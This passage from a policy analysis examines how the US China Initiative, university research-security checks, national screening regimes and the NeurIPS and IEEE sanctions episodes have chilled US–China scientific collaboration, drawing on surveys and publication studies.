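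But the loss was very large, and it could come before any verdict. In Calfee and Craswell's model, only people who break the rule are penalized, but Chen lost his laboratory even though no court convicted him. Clearer rules help less when an investigation alone can do this much damage, because a scientist who knows exactly where the limit is and stays within it may still be investigated by mistake.

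### What scientists said they feared

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities online between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 42% were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

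Of the 445 people who intended to avoid federal grants, about 84% said one reason was fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% cited worry that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. At least half therefore gave both reasons. Simpler forms and a promise not to prosecute honest errors would address the fear of mistakes, but would do much less for scientists who expect suspicion however well they fill in the forms.

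These percentages probably overstate fear among Chinese American scientists as a whole. There is no complete list of them from which to draw a random sample, and frightened people had more reason to answer, a bias that Xie and colleagues warn about. They conducted the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which scientists founded in response to Chen's arrest, but two earlier surveys gave similar results. Respondents also had other reasons to be afraid. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

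In the survey, engineers and computer scientists were more likely than other respondents to consider avoiding federal grants. The difference disappeared once Xie and colleagues accounted for fear of doing research, so that fear seems to explain it. This group is the survey's closest match to AI researchers, many of whom work in computer science departments.

A 2021 survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li, which Aghion and colleagues cite, covered 1,949 researchers at leading US universities. Among those whose recent research involved China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. Of these, 61% said they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative, which was the most common reason. This is the most direct evidence that the programme itself ended joint work, because it covers actions rather than intentions, although it depends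 on researchers' own accounts of their motives.

Departures from the United States are easier to observe than withdrawals from collaboration. Xie and colleagues tracked scientists' moves through the addresses on their papers and found that return migration to China sped up after 2018 in most fields. SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, summarises the version published in 2023 as finding that departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. But the number of junior scientists returning had already reached four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, as Chinese universities offered more money and prestige, so some of the later departures would have happened without any prosecutions.

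### What happened to American scientists' work

Jia and colleagues measured scientists' output rather than their fear. They compared changes in the output of 35,140 US life scientists who had coauthored papers with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with those of 78,086 whose foreign coauthors were all from other countries. They treated 2019 as the first year the investigations could have affected publications, and adjusted for each scientist's earlier output and for Asian heritage. Borchert and colleagues also compared changes between groups in their study of exporters.

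Scientists with Chinese ties published about 2% fewer papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%. They had followed similar trends to the comparison group before the investigations, and the gap opened in 2019. They did not make up for the lost joint work by collaborating more with researchers in other countries.

The fall in citations is harder to interpret than the fall in papers. Jia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the work became less valuable or other scientists became less willing to cite it. Flynn and colleagues found that research teams in China cited American work less after 2016, relative to British work. Scientists with Chinese coauthors may have had more readers in China, so some of the 10% fall in citations may have come from those readers citing them less.

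The effect was no larger at universities where the press had reported an investigation than at others. This fits a chilling effect better than harm mainly from suspended grants and closed laboratories, which should have been concentrated where those things happened. However, many investigations never became public, so some of the other universities may have had them too.

Interviews with 12 scientists help explain these withdrawals. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the laboratory. Others had not been investigated but felt they had to choose between federal money and Chinese partners. They knew they could technically keep both, but thought it too risky because any reporting mistake might attract intense scrutiny. They also described frequent meetings with administrators to keep up with changing rules. They withdrew because of fear of enforcement,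 the burden of compliance and doubt about what the rules would be next.

Several of the scientists had moved to new topics. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats such moves as a way of adapting. The loss may not show up in a count of papers, because a scientist who abandons a joint project for a less promising one may publish just as much.

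### Chinese researchers and their American coauthors

Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American coauthors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by about 6% relative to the second group's, and the number of papers it published in leading journals fell by about 9%. The total number of papers hardly changed.

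Established partnerships held up better than new ones. The chance that a Chinese researcher would publish with a new or recent American coauthor fell by 1.8 percentage points, from about 24.5%, while publishing with long-standing American coauthors became slightly more common. The Chinese researchers found replacements in other countries, but with weaker publication records. A university that looked only for terminated projects would have missed much of the damage, because a partnership that never begins has no contract to cancel.

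Losing an American coauthor also reduced output by more than that person's share of the work. If one of a paper's four authors is American, a proportional loss would be a quarter of a paper. Publications in leading journals fell by about four times the proportional loss, roughly what one would expect if every American coauthor had been indispensable. The most cited third of Chinese researchers lost the most, about 16 citations a year, compared with three for the middle third.

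The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain. Without adjusting for field, seniority and earlier output, the two groups often followed different trends even before 2018. Aghion and colleagues also mention a study by Li and Wang with a similar design that found a considerably smaller effect.

### Students and researchers with no ties to China

Flynn and colleagues studied the period from 2016, when hostile rhetoric about China increased during the US presidential campaign. Using online CVs, they found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who came were 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries. Using publication records, they also compared about 45,000 ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States with similar colleagues. The Chinese group's output fell by 8 to 11%, depending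 on the measure, and its members were 10% more likely to stop publishing.

Output fell by about 8% both for scientists with some professional tie to China and for those with none, meaning no Chinese coauthors, grants or former addresses, and no citations of Chinese work. It fell by about 5% among people with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom were probably born in America. Somebody with no foreign ties has almost nothing to disclose, so an unclear disclosure rule cannot explain much of this loss. Flynn and colleagues attribute it to perceived hostility. They add that Chinese American professors may have depended more on Chinese graduate students, who were now going elsewhere, and that this could have reduced output even among professors who were not afraid.

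Flynn and colleagues found no clear fall in output among researchers in China, which seems to conflict with the results of Aghion and colleagues. But the two teams measured different things. Flynn and colleagues selected researchers who cited a lot of American work, not those who wrote papers with Americans, and their data stop in 2019. Joint projects take years to finish, so some of the losses would have appeared only later.

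### Prosecutions, the pandemic, visas and Chinese policy

The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* dates the peak of joint technical research between the two countries to 2019. The China Initiative could explain the decline that followed, but so could the pandemic, which began a few months later. The main studies differ in how well they can rule out causes other than pressure from the US government.

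| Study | What it measures | Data end | Pandemic ruled out? | US visa policy ruled out? | China's own policies ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, survey | Fear and intentions | March 2022 | No | No | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Output and citations of US scientists | 2021 | Partly | No | Partly |
| Aghion and colleagues | Coauthorship, output and citations of Chinese scientists | 2021 | Partly | No | Mostly |
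| Flynn and colleagues | Mobility, citation and output | 2019 | Yes | Mostly | Partly |

The pandemic cannot explain the results of Flynn and colleagues because their data end before it. The data used by Jia and colleagues include the pandemic, but the decline they found began in 2019 and was steepest in fields that depended most on NIH money and on work with China. Leaving out papers about COVID did not change their result. Aghion and colleagues compared two groups of researchers who lived in China and went through the same lockdowns, though travel to America and to Europe may have recovered at different rates.

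Visa policy is harder to rule out. In 2018, the same year as the China Initiative and the NIH letter, the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their "China Initiative" effect includes the effects of all the restrictions on joint research that the Trump administration introduced that year. Flynn and colleagues have better evidence. The changes they found began two years before the visa restrictions, and visa refusals for Chinese students did not jump in 2016. They also obtained application records from two universities. After 2016, Chinese applications fell by about a third relative to others at the university in a Republican-leaning state, but not at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. Students apply before any consulate considers their visas, so refusals could not have directly caused this drop. But two universities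 are a very small sample.

China had long paid scientists to return from abroad, and in March 2020 it stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. The 2020 change applied to both groups in Aghion and colleagues' study, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Flynn and colleagues found no rise in the share of students choosing Chinese universities for their doctorates, so better opportunities at home do not seem to explain the missing students.

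None of these studies separates the effect of the prosecutions from that of the NIH investigations or general political hostility. Flynn and colleagues found that the withdrawal began too early for prosecutions to have caused all of it. Prosecutions probably caused some of it, since Lee and Li's respondents named the China Initiative as their reason and Jia and colleagues found no divergence until after 2018. Unclear rules account for a still smaller part, mostly because scientists feared making a mistake on a form.

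### After the programme ended

On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced that the China Initiative was not the right approach. He still regarded the Chinese government as a significant threat, but said that grouping the cases under one name had contributed to "a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to cases linked to China or viewed people with family ties there differently (WorldECR, 2022). The announcement followed a months-long review and the loss of high-profile cases against scientists of Chinese origin (Roll Call, *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats*, 2022). A broader strategy against hostile states replaced the programme.

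Olsen dropped the label and promised a different approach to enforcement, but he did not rewrite the disclosure rules or protect anyone who had made an honest mistake. Funding agencies kept investigating researchers, according to Jia and colleagues, and universities kept changing their policies on work with China. A scientist who had dropped a Chinese partner in 2020 for fear of an error on a grant form had little new reason to resume the collaboration.

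It is unknown whether many went back. The data in all four main studies end by March 2022, only weeks after the announcement. Most of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed expected the tensions to last.

The NIH was slower to acknowledge the harm. In 2024 its director, Monica Bertagnolli, said that government actions had unintentionally created a difficult climate for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on politics in health research. She promised to draw up new guidelines with universities to repair relations. The head of the Asian American Scholar Forum welcomed written policies because they make decisions more transparent and leave less room for racial bias, but other scientists were unconvinced.

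Flynn and colleagues report that since 2025 the second Trump administration has revoked some Chinese students' visas and increased its scrutiny of research visas connected to Chinese institutions. Scientists who had stayed away from collaboration after 2022 because they expected the pressure to return had some reason to do so.

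## University research-security checks and the projects they stop

A scientist who wants to work with a foreign partner usually needs the university's approval. Universities now check these partnerships under research-security policies, which governments adopt to stop foreign states from misusing or improperly acquiring domestic research.

University research-security checks address a real danger. Rihab Taha, an Iraqi microbiologist, earned a doctorate at the University of East Anglia in the 1980s and later helped run Iraq's biological weapons programme. A check on her as a student might have helped. John Roth's university identified the risk and warned him not to take military research data to China, but he took it anyway.

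There is less evidence that open collaboration has done harm of this kind. *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how technology with military uses could leak when Chinese institutions recruit researchers from Western universities. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* reports that American universities took money from foreign organisations on US government watch lists. Such payments may give the funders influence over a university, but they don't show that any technology leaked.

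### Four points where an official can stop a project

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university wants to work with a professor in Shanghai on detecting deception in language models. They plan to publish everything. She would pay for her share with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large funder of American basic research. The professor's university is not on any US list, but one of his doctoral students works part-time at an institute that is on one.

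She first has to disclose her positions and sources of research support, including foreign ones. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which President Trump issued in January 2021, required funding agencies to standardise these disclosures. It also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to have a research-security programme, according to COGR, an association of research universities. The White House published guidelines for the programmes in July 2024, but parts of them were still unfinished in autumn 2025.

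The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added more conditions. Northern Illinois University's *NSF Policy & System Update* lists the resulting NSF rules, which include security training, limits on funding for universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes (Chinese state-backed language and culture centres), and a ban on members of "malign" foreign talent programmes. These rules don't forbid the Shanghai project. But if the professor has offered to pay for her travel, an administrator who is unsure whether that counts as foreign research support may tell her to drop the plan.

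The research office then runs the partners' names through screening software, which finds a match for the student's institute. Export law does not necessarily end an open project like this one, even if the institute is on the Entity List. NSF plans a stricter rule, described in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter to researchers dated 8 July 2026. Grant holders will not be able to use NSF money to collaborate with bodies on US restricted-party lists or with their employees. Ohio State University counts 12 such lists. Under that rule, the student would have to leave, but the others could continue without him. An official who suspects that he would keep helping informally may still reject the whole group.

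Next, a committee or security officer rates the project's risk. In 2024, NSF introduced TRUST, its own method for rating proposals. NSF's research security chief, Rebecca Keiser, warned at the time against being "fixated on achieving zero risk" (Mervis, 2026, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*). Reviewers may disagree about the same project if one focuses on the fact that it is published work that makes models safer and another on its use of advanced AI and its link to a Chinese university. NSF has since decided that no safeguards are enough when a partner is on a list. Reviewers therefore no longer need to judge listed partners, but they still need to judge the professor's own university.

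As a last step, once the ban takes effect, the scientist and an official who can bind the university must both certify that they comply. The law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* that mistakes could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages for knowingly false claims. Steptoe also notes that NSF has not yet set out the policy's full scope. The University of Kentucky reminds researchers in *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that NSF gave it $37.3 million in fiscal 2026 and that continued funding depends on compliance. Giving up one joint paper is a small loss compared with losing that funding.

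Mild caution at each step adds up. As an invented example, suppose that each of four officials wrongly stops one lawful project in ten, independently of the others. The share that survives is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

About a third of lawful projects would fail, even though each official approves nine out of ten. The loss would be smaller if the officials tended to object to the same projects. It would be larger if scientists stopped proposing projects because they expected trouble, and nobody would record those unproposed projects as refusals.

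### American rules and bills in 2026

NSF's planned ban would bar collaboration with listed bodies on NSF-funded research. It would also bar senior researchers on an NSF grant from holding a position at a listed body or taking its research money. The ban would not stop them from writing a paper with a colleague at a listed university on a project that NSF doesn't fund, so a university that forbids such a paper because of the NSF rule is overcomplying.

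The ban's start date is also unclear. NSF meant to introduce it in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, together with new guidance for grant holders. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reports that NSF removed several other provisions from that guidance in late October, but the article does not mention the ban on listed bodies. The removed provisions matched a White House budget office proposal that would reshape grants across the government. The proposal would also limit federal funding for international collaboration, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (Van Deelen, 2026). Congress has blocked the budget office from taking it further until 11 December. A university planning a three-year project therefore has to guess when the ban will start and whether the proposed funding limits will take effect.

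The SAFE Research Act, which John Moolenaar offered in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), would go further by denying a federal award to a researcher whose collaborators are affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". The AAU, an association of leading American research universities, objected that each agency would run its own waiver process with no common standard, and predicted an "unquestionable chilling effect". Congress left the act out of the defence law for fiscal 2026. According to AIP, a federation of physics societies, Congress instead extended a milder provision that discourages the Pentagon from funding basic research with certain Russian and Chinese institutions but allows waivers.

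The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would bar federal research money from any collaboration with listed foreign bodies. The House version counts exchanging results and giving access to datasets or software as collaboration, and lets agency heads add any other arrangement. Under that definition, sending a listed university a set of test questions for AI models could count if a federal grant had paid for the work. Because agency heads could expand the definition, a research office could not be certain what falls outside the ban.

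### Canada, Britain and the Netherlands

Other countries give officials different amounts to go on.

| Regime | Published list of sensitive fields | Published list of foreign institutions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, planned NSF ban | No | Yes, 12 lists | University certifies to NSF |
| Canada, 2024 policy | Yes | Yes | Funding agency |
| Britain, student and researcher clearance | Yes | No | Foreign Office |
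| Netherlands | Not settled | No | University, case by case |

Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern is the clearest of the four. A federal agency will refuse a grant if the project advances a sensitive field and a participating researcher is also affiliated with, or supported by, an organisation on a named list. OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations JSON* notes that the list excludes nobody outside this policy. According to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the agencies began phasing the policy in for funding opportunities launched from 1 May 2024, and researchers with a named role must attest that they comply. AI is one of the sensitive fields, so a Canadian version of the deception project would be ineligible until the student with the second job left it.

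Even this system can cause confusion. Canada also has a Sensitive Technology List, which has the same headings as the funding policy's list of fields but does not replace it. The University of Waterloo has to explain this to researchers in its *Sensitive Technology List (STL)*.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) vets people rather than projects. Foreigners who want to do postgraduate study or research in certain science and technology subjects need clearance before they apply for a visa. The government wants to keep knowledge of advanced conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction from spreading, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, which describes the scheme as "country-agnostic". But Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (2022) reports that citizens of the European Union, Switzerland, the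 United States and five other countries are exempt. A student in Shanghai might need clearance to spend a year in a British laboratory, but not to collaborate with it online.

Dutch universities mostly make their own decisions about screening, and Delft University of Technology has screened people since 2022, according to Delta's *A new nationwide screening for knowledge security will be introduced*. In April 2025 the Dutch government proposed a law under which a state agency would screen anyone wanting to work with sensitive knowledge. The Organization for World Peace names generative AI as one of the fields covered. The Government of the Netherlands' *Screening for researchers wising to handle sensitive knowledge* (2025) estimated about 8,000 screenings a year.

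Delta, the Delft university paper, reports that the Dutch proposal has stalled partly because the education ministry is struggling to define which fields it should cover. The economic affairs ministry had already tried and failed to do this. The Dutch academy of sciences, KNAW, called mass screening too imprecise and virtually impossible to carry out. The agency cannot start before 2028, according to Ad Valvas' *Screening of foreign students and researchers still years away* (2026). Until then, a Dutch university considering the deception project has to assess the partner, the topic and the possible uses itself.

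The European Union has left these decisions to its members and their universities. Its 2024 recommendation on research security is not binding and names no countries. ISDP (2026), a Stockholm think tank, argues that the wording of European policy can cause excessive restrictions. When officials describe openness and security as a trade-off and tell researchers it may be "necessary" to "close" some work, researchers tend to see security as a constraint on collaboration.

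### Refusals, delays and cancelled partnerships

Formal refusals appear to be rare where governments count them. Global News reported that by November 2023 Canada had rejected 36 of 1,743 applications, about 2%, under guidelines that came before the 2024 policy. Some of the rejected projects may have been dangerous, and the figure leaves out any project that a scientist or university abandoned before applying, which is where overcompliance would occur.

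Britain has better data on security-clearance delays. A survey by the Russell Group, which represents leading British universities, covered 1,450 students and staff. Students' clearances took 53 working days on average, against an official limit of 30, and some fully funded doctoral students went to other countries instead, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’*. In November 2025 a minister said officials had processed 98% of the past year's applications within 30 working days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). The scheme has probably become faster, though people with long waits may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would have inflated its average.

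The remaining 2% can still suffer badly. Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026) describes a Syrian academic who could not visit his dying father because of a delay. The checks cause these losses, but the losses aren't overcompliance, because the applicants had no choice about waiting.

The most direct evidence of universities going beyond a rule comes from the Pentagon (now the Department of War). In August 2026 it ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign collaborations within two weeks. They had to review ties to institutions on its Section 1286 list, named after a provision of a 2018 defence law. The list has 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*. The Pentagon made eligibility for future federal research funding depend on the audit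 and on plans that included ending "problematic partnerships".

By 19 October the universities had taken more than 80 actions to end partnerships, an average of nearly three each. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that some of these actions were "precautionary" and involved bodies not on the list. The Pentagon has not said how many, or what the projects were about. Joseph Jewell, an assistant secretary, praised seven of the universities for not "settling for minimum compliance".

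Vague wording can explain only part of this. "Problematic" is a vague word, and two weeks is too short to examine a partnership properly. But the universities had funding at stake, and an official wanted them to do more than the minimum. A more precise definition would have made little difference to a university trying to please the Pentagon.

Elsewhere, the evidence is mostly testimony. The Dutch government says universities have become more cautious about certain collaborations, but gives no numbers. In Britain, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026) reports that a University of Manchester study found that academics were critical of heightened security measures and warned of a "chilling effect" on collaboration. Aghion and colleagues measured how the American restrictions of 2018 affected coauthorship, but nobody seems to have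 done the same for any of these four regimes.

### Whether published lists reduce caution

Universities Canada, which represents the country's universities, welcomed the "clarity" of the 2024 lists. An administrator can quickly look up the Shanghai university, see that it is not listed and know that the funding policy does not bar its professor.

But the Canadian government discourages universities from relying on that answer. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry behind the policy, warns that collaborations with unlisted organisations may still be risky and encourages universities to take an "enhanced posture" towards all partnerships in sensitive fields. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Federal Policies* repeats the warning and advises researchers to keep consulting the list after they win a grant. An institution's absence from the list also doesn't mean the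 government has cleared it. A Government of Canada (2024) briefing explains that the Wuhan Institute of Virology is missing partly because Canada's public health agency would already regulate work with it.

The warnings make sense for security, since a foreign military could work through an institute that no government has listed yet. But they bring back much of the doubt that the list removed. An administrator who knows that some unlisted partners may be dangerous, but not which ones, can most easily avoid blame by turning down everyone from the same country. The Pentagon's precautionary terminations fit this pattern, though without the partners' names nobody can tell whether the universities were avoiding China as a whole or had particular reasons for concern.

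Application records could show whether Canadian universities are avoiding only the listed Chinese universities or all of them. If joint applications with listed Chinese universities fell after May 2024 while those with unlisted ones held steady, Canadian universities would be avoiding only the listed ones. If both fell equally, and applications with partners in other countries did not, they would probably be avoiding China as a whole.

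Britain also offers universities advice on individual cases. Its Research Collaboration Advice Team has handled more than 500 since March 2022, and AI is among its most common topics, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). Universities themselves raised most of the cases that needed detailed advice. In the team's 2023 and 2025 surveys, they reported growing confidence in managing the risks. Unlike a list of forbidden partners, an adviser can tell a university that a particular project is acceptable. But greater confidence could mean that universities approve more projects or feel surer about refusing them, and the team has not reported how many of the projects went ahead.

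## A conference and technical bodies that misread sanctions lists

NeurIPS made its sanctions mistake in public in March 2026, whereas university research offices make most of their cautious decisions in private. Readers can therefore follow almost day by day what the organisers got wrong, who objected and what changed.

### NeurIPS from 23 to 27 March 2026

On Monday 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit registered in California, released its handbook for authors. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, reproduces the original clause, in which the foundation wrote that US law prohibited it from providing "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions. The foundation counted peer review, editing and publishing as services, and concluded that it could not accept papers from these institutions. It linked to OFAC's general search tool to show which institutions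 it meant.

On Wednesday the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computer scientists, called for a boycott of NeurIPS. Zhan's (2026) report for the newspaper Guangming Daily, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*, says the federation urged all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to the conference and to refuse it any academic service, which would include reviewing. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its directory of recommended conferences and journals. Chinese universities use the federation's ratings in promotion and performance reviews, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese trade-press report on another AI conference.

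On Thursday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger federation of scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Individual researchers also withdrew. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names two Tencent researchers who turned down senior roles at the conference and a University of Illinois professor who declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review any papers that year. She told her followers that she had no tie to any listed institution or sanctioned country, according to The Transmitter.

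On Friday 27 March CAST stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. Soon afterwards the conference reversed its policy and apologised, as Baptista reported for Reuters.

Papers were not due until May, so the organisers almost certainly didn't reject anyone's work under the mistaken rule. But the conference lost reviewers and goodwill in those four days.

### The list that applied and the lists that did not

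Only the SDN List gave NeurIPS a reason to reject papers. The search tool also covers a list of companies that the US government links to China's military industry, but that list bans trading in their shares, which has no bearing on reviewing their employees' papers. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on it, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The Wire China reports that the conference also shut out the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, and that the exclusion appeared to extend to their collaborators. A university scientist with a coauthor at Huawei therefore also had reason to worry.

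Huawei's position shows how easily the lists can be confused:

| List | Department | Main effect | Huawei on it? | In the tool NeurIPS linked to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List | Treasury | Freezes property and forbids almost all dealings | No | Yes |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Forbids trading the company's securities | Yes | Yes |
| Entity List | Commerce | Requires a licence for particular exports | Yes | No |

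The tool also includes organisations in Russia, Iran and elsewhere. According to the WIRED article *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the United States limits some kinds of business with organisations outside the SDN List but has no rules about their academic publishing or conference attendance.

An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page also confused the lists, putting Huawei, SenseTime and SMIC on the SDN List. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that Huawei's researchers were still excluded after the correction on 27 March, which had in fact let them back in.

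NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and wrote that it had never intended to restrict anyone beyond its legal obligations. It said the corrected policy was consistent with its own past practice and with that of ACM and IEEE, two large computing and engineering societies. Baptista likewise reported that earlier NeurIPS restrictions had covered only the SDN List. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* is more critical, attributing the broad clause to lawyers making conservative choices in a grey area. These explanations are compatible, since a cautious lawyer may have recommended a broad check that the organisers then mistook for a legal duty. But the foundation dropped the wider restrictions within days, without any new permission from the government, which suggests it had misread the rule.

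NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, is much clearer, but it excludes SDNs and anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN" without defining affiliation. A doctoral student with a part-time job at an SDN could not tell from this wording whether a paper written entirely at the university would be allowed. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule depends on ownership, which is easier to check than affiliation. The policy also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

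It is uncertain whether the law requires NeurIPS to reject every paper from an SDN. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has decided whether peer review is a forbidden service. The main US sanctions statute exempts the import and export of information, but the exemption may cover only finished work and exclude assistance in producing it.

OFAC's past decisions suggest leniency but don't settle the matter. According to The Transmitter, OFAC in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. Caixin reports that ordinary peer review and copyediting were allowed, but that substantially rewriting a paper or co-writing it with a sanctioned party might not be. A NeurIPS reviewer who criticises a paper and asks for another experiment seems closer to ordinary review. But the 2004 decision concerned embargoed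 countries, and the restrictions on named SDNs are separate. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that a public conference could let sanctioned people speak under certain conditions, such as no payments and no technical assistance, but it limited that decision to the facts of the case.

NeurIPS may therefore still be overcomplying when it rejects submissions from every SDN. It has little reason to find out by breaking the rule, because the rejected authors would get most of the benefit.

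### What lasted after the apology

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) did not reverse its decision when NeurIPS did. Its *Statement* (2026) redirected the travel money to Chinese conferences and to international ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also barred applicants for CAST-funded projects from presenting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements. The Wire China found weeks later that CAST still held this position.

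The measure is narrower than some accounts suggest. It applies to CAST's own projects and did not forbid anyone to submit. CAST said it would still recognise a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it fairly. Yet a Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair, a senior role overseeing reviews, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided to stay away because they feared that submitting would look "politically incorrect" in China and damage their careers.

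NeurIPS's mistake led to overcompliance on the Chinese side, which continued after the organisers had corrected the mistake on the American side. Under CAST's statement as written, a scientist who never applies to CAST for money loses nothing, but may not trust a future promotion committee to read it so narrowly. Clearer US rules cannot remove that fear, so CAST, the CCF or the universities would have to promise not to hold a NeurIPS paper against its authors.

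If one author cannot risk having a paper at NeurIPS, the co-authors must leave that person out or publish elsewhere. A researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was struggling to decide whether to submit, partly because his collaborators worked in different regions, institutions and companies and faced different constraints.

We can't tell from these interviews how many people stayed away. NetEase's *投稿破 3 万、OpenAI 帮审稿* (2026) puts total submissions at more than 30,000, up from a little over 21,500 the year before. But submissions had already more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, and a large increase elsewhere could hide a fall in China. NeurIPS could settle much of this by publishing the number of submissions by country for 2025 and 2026, with separate figures for companies on the military-industry list.

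IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, offers a rough comparison. In 2026 the CCF downgraded it from category A to category B, but Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. Leiphone concluded that people may overestimate the influence of CCF ratings. This gives some reason to doubt that the NeurIPS boycott was universal. However, a high share does not show that submissions held steady from the year before, and a lower rating deters authors less than a call to boycott a conference on political grounds.

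NeurIPS still invited Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, to give a talk in Sydney in December. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会* (2026), he is the first scholar working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main conference. The choice shows that the organisers wanted Chinese participation, though a prominent institute director has less to fear from submitting or speaking than a junior researcher.

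The reviewers are harder to trace. Tan welcomed the clarification but still objected to unilateral American control over academic publishing. NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025, so a few resignations would not have stopped the conference, although a widespread boycott could have. The effect on AI safety is unknown, because NeurIPS covers all of machine learning and nobody seems to have counted the safety papers or reviewers it lost.

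### IEEE and Huawei's reviewers in 2019

IEEE made a similar mistake with a different list in 2019. That May, the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List. IEEE, which is based in the United States and publishes many of the main engineering journals, then barred Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers. They could still submit papers and attend conferences.

IEEE worried that sending an unpublished manuscript to a reviewer at Huawei might count as exporting technology to a listed company. But the Export Administration Regulations already treated a manuscript as published, and therefore outside the controls, when its author sent it to a foreign reviewer intending to make it public if the journal accepted it. So the regulations did not control ordinary journal articles sent to Huawei employees for review.

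The ban became public at the end of May, and the CCF responded much as it would in 2026. On 2 June IEEE lifted the ban after the Commerce Department confirmed that Huawei's staff could review and edit. IEEE's lawyers had not been satisfied by the existing text, but they accepted a direct answer from the regulator. This is consistent with doubt about the law being the main cause of the ban, since the penalties, the politics and Huawei's listing had not changed.

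*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that the 2026 correction is more fragile than the 2019 one. In 2019 a government department stated what the law allowed, whereas in 2026 the NeurIPS Foundation changed its own interpretation and OFAC gave no new guidance on peer review, so a future board or a more cautious lawyer could change it back. This worry is fair for SDNs, whose position is still uncertain, but less convincing for Huawei, because a ban on trading its shares gives a conference no plausible reason to refuse its papers.

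### Standards meetings with listed companies

Huawei's listing also caused trouble in the meetings where engineers write technical standards, the specifications that let equipment from different companies work together. Engineers from competing companies spend years circulating and arguing over draft designs for a mobile network standard. Huawei was one of the largest contributors to the 5G standards, so American companies could not easily take part without dealing with it.

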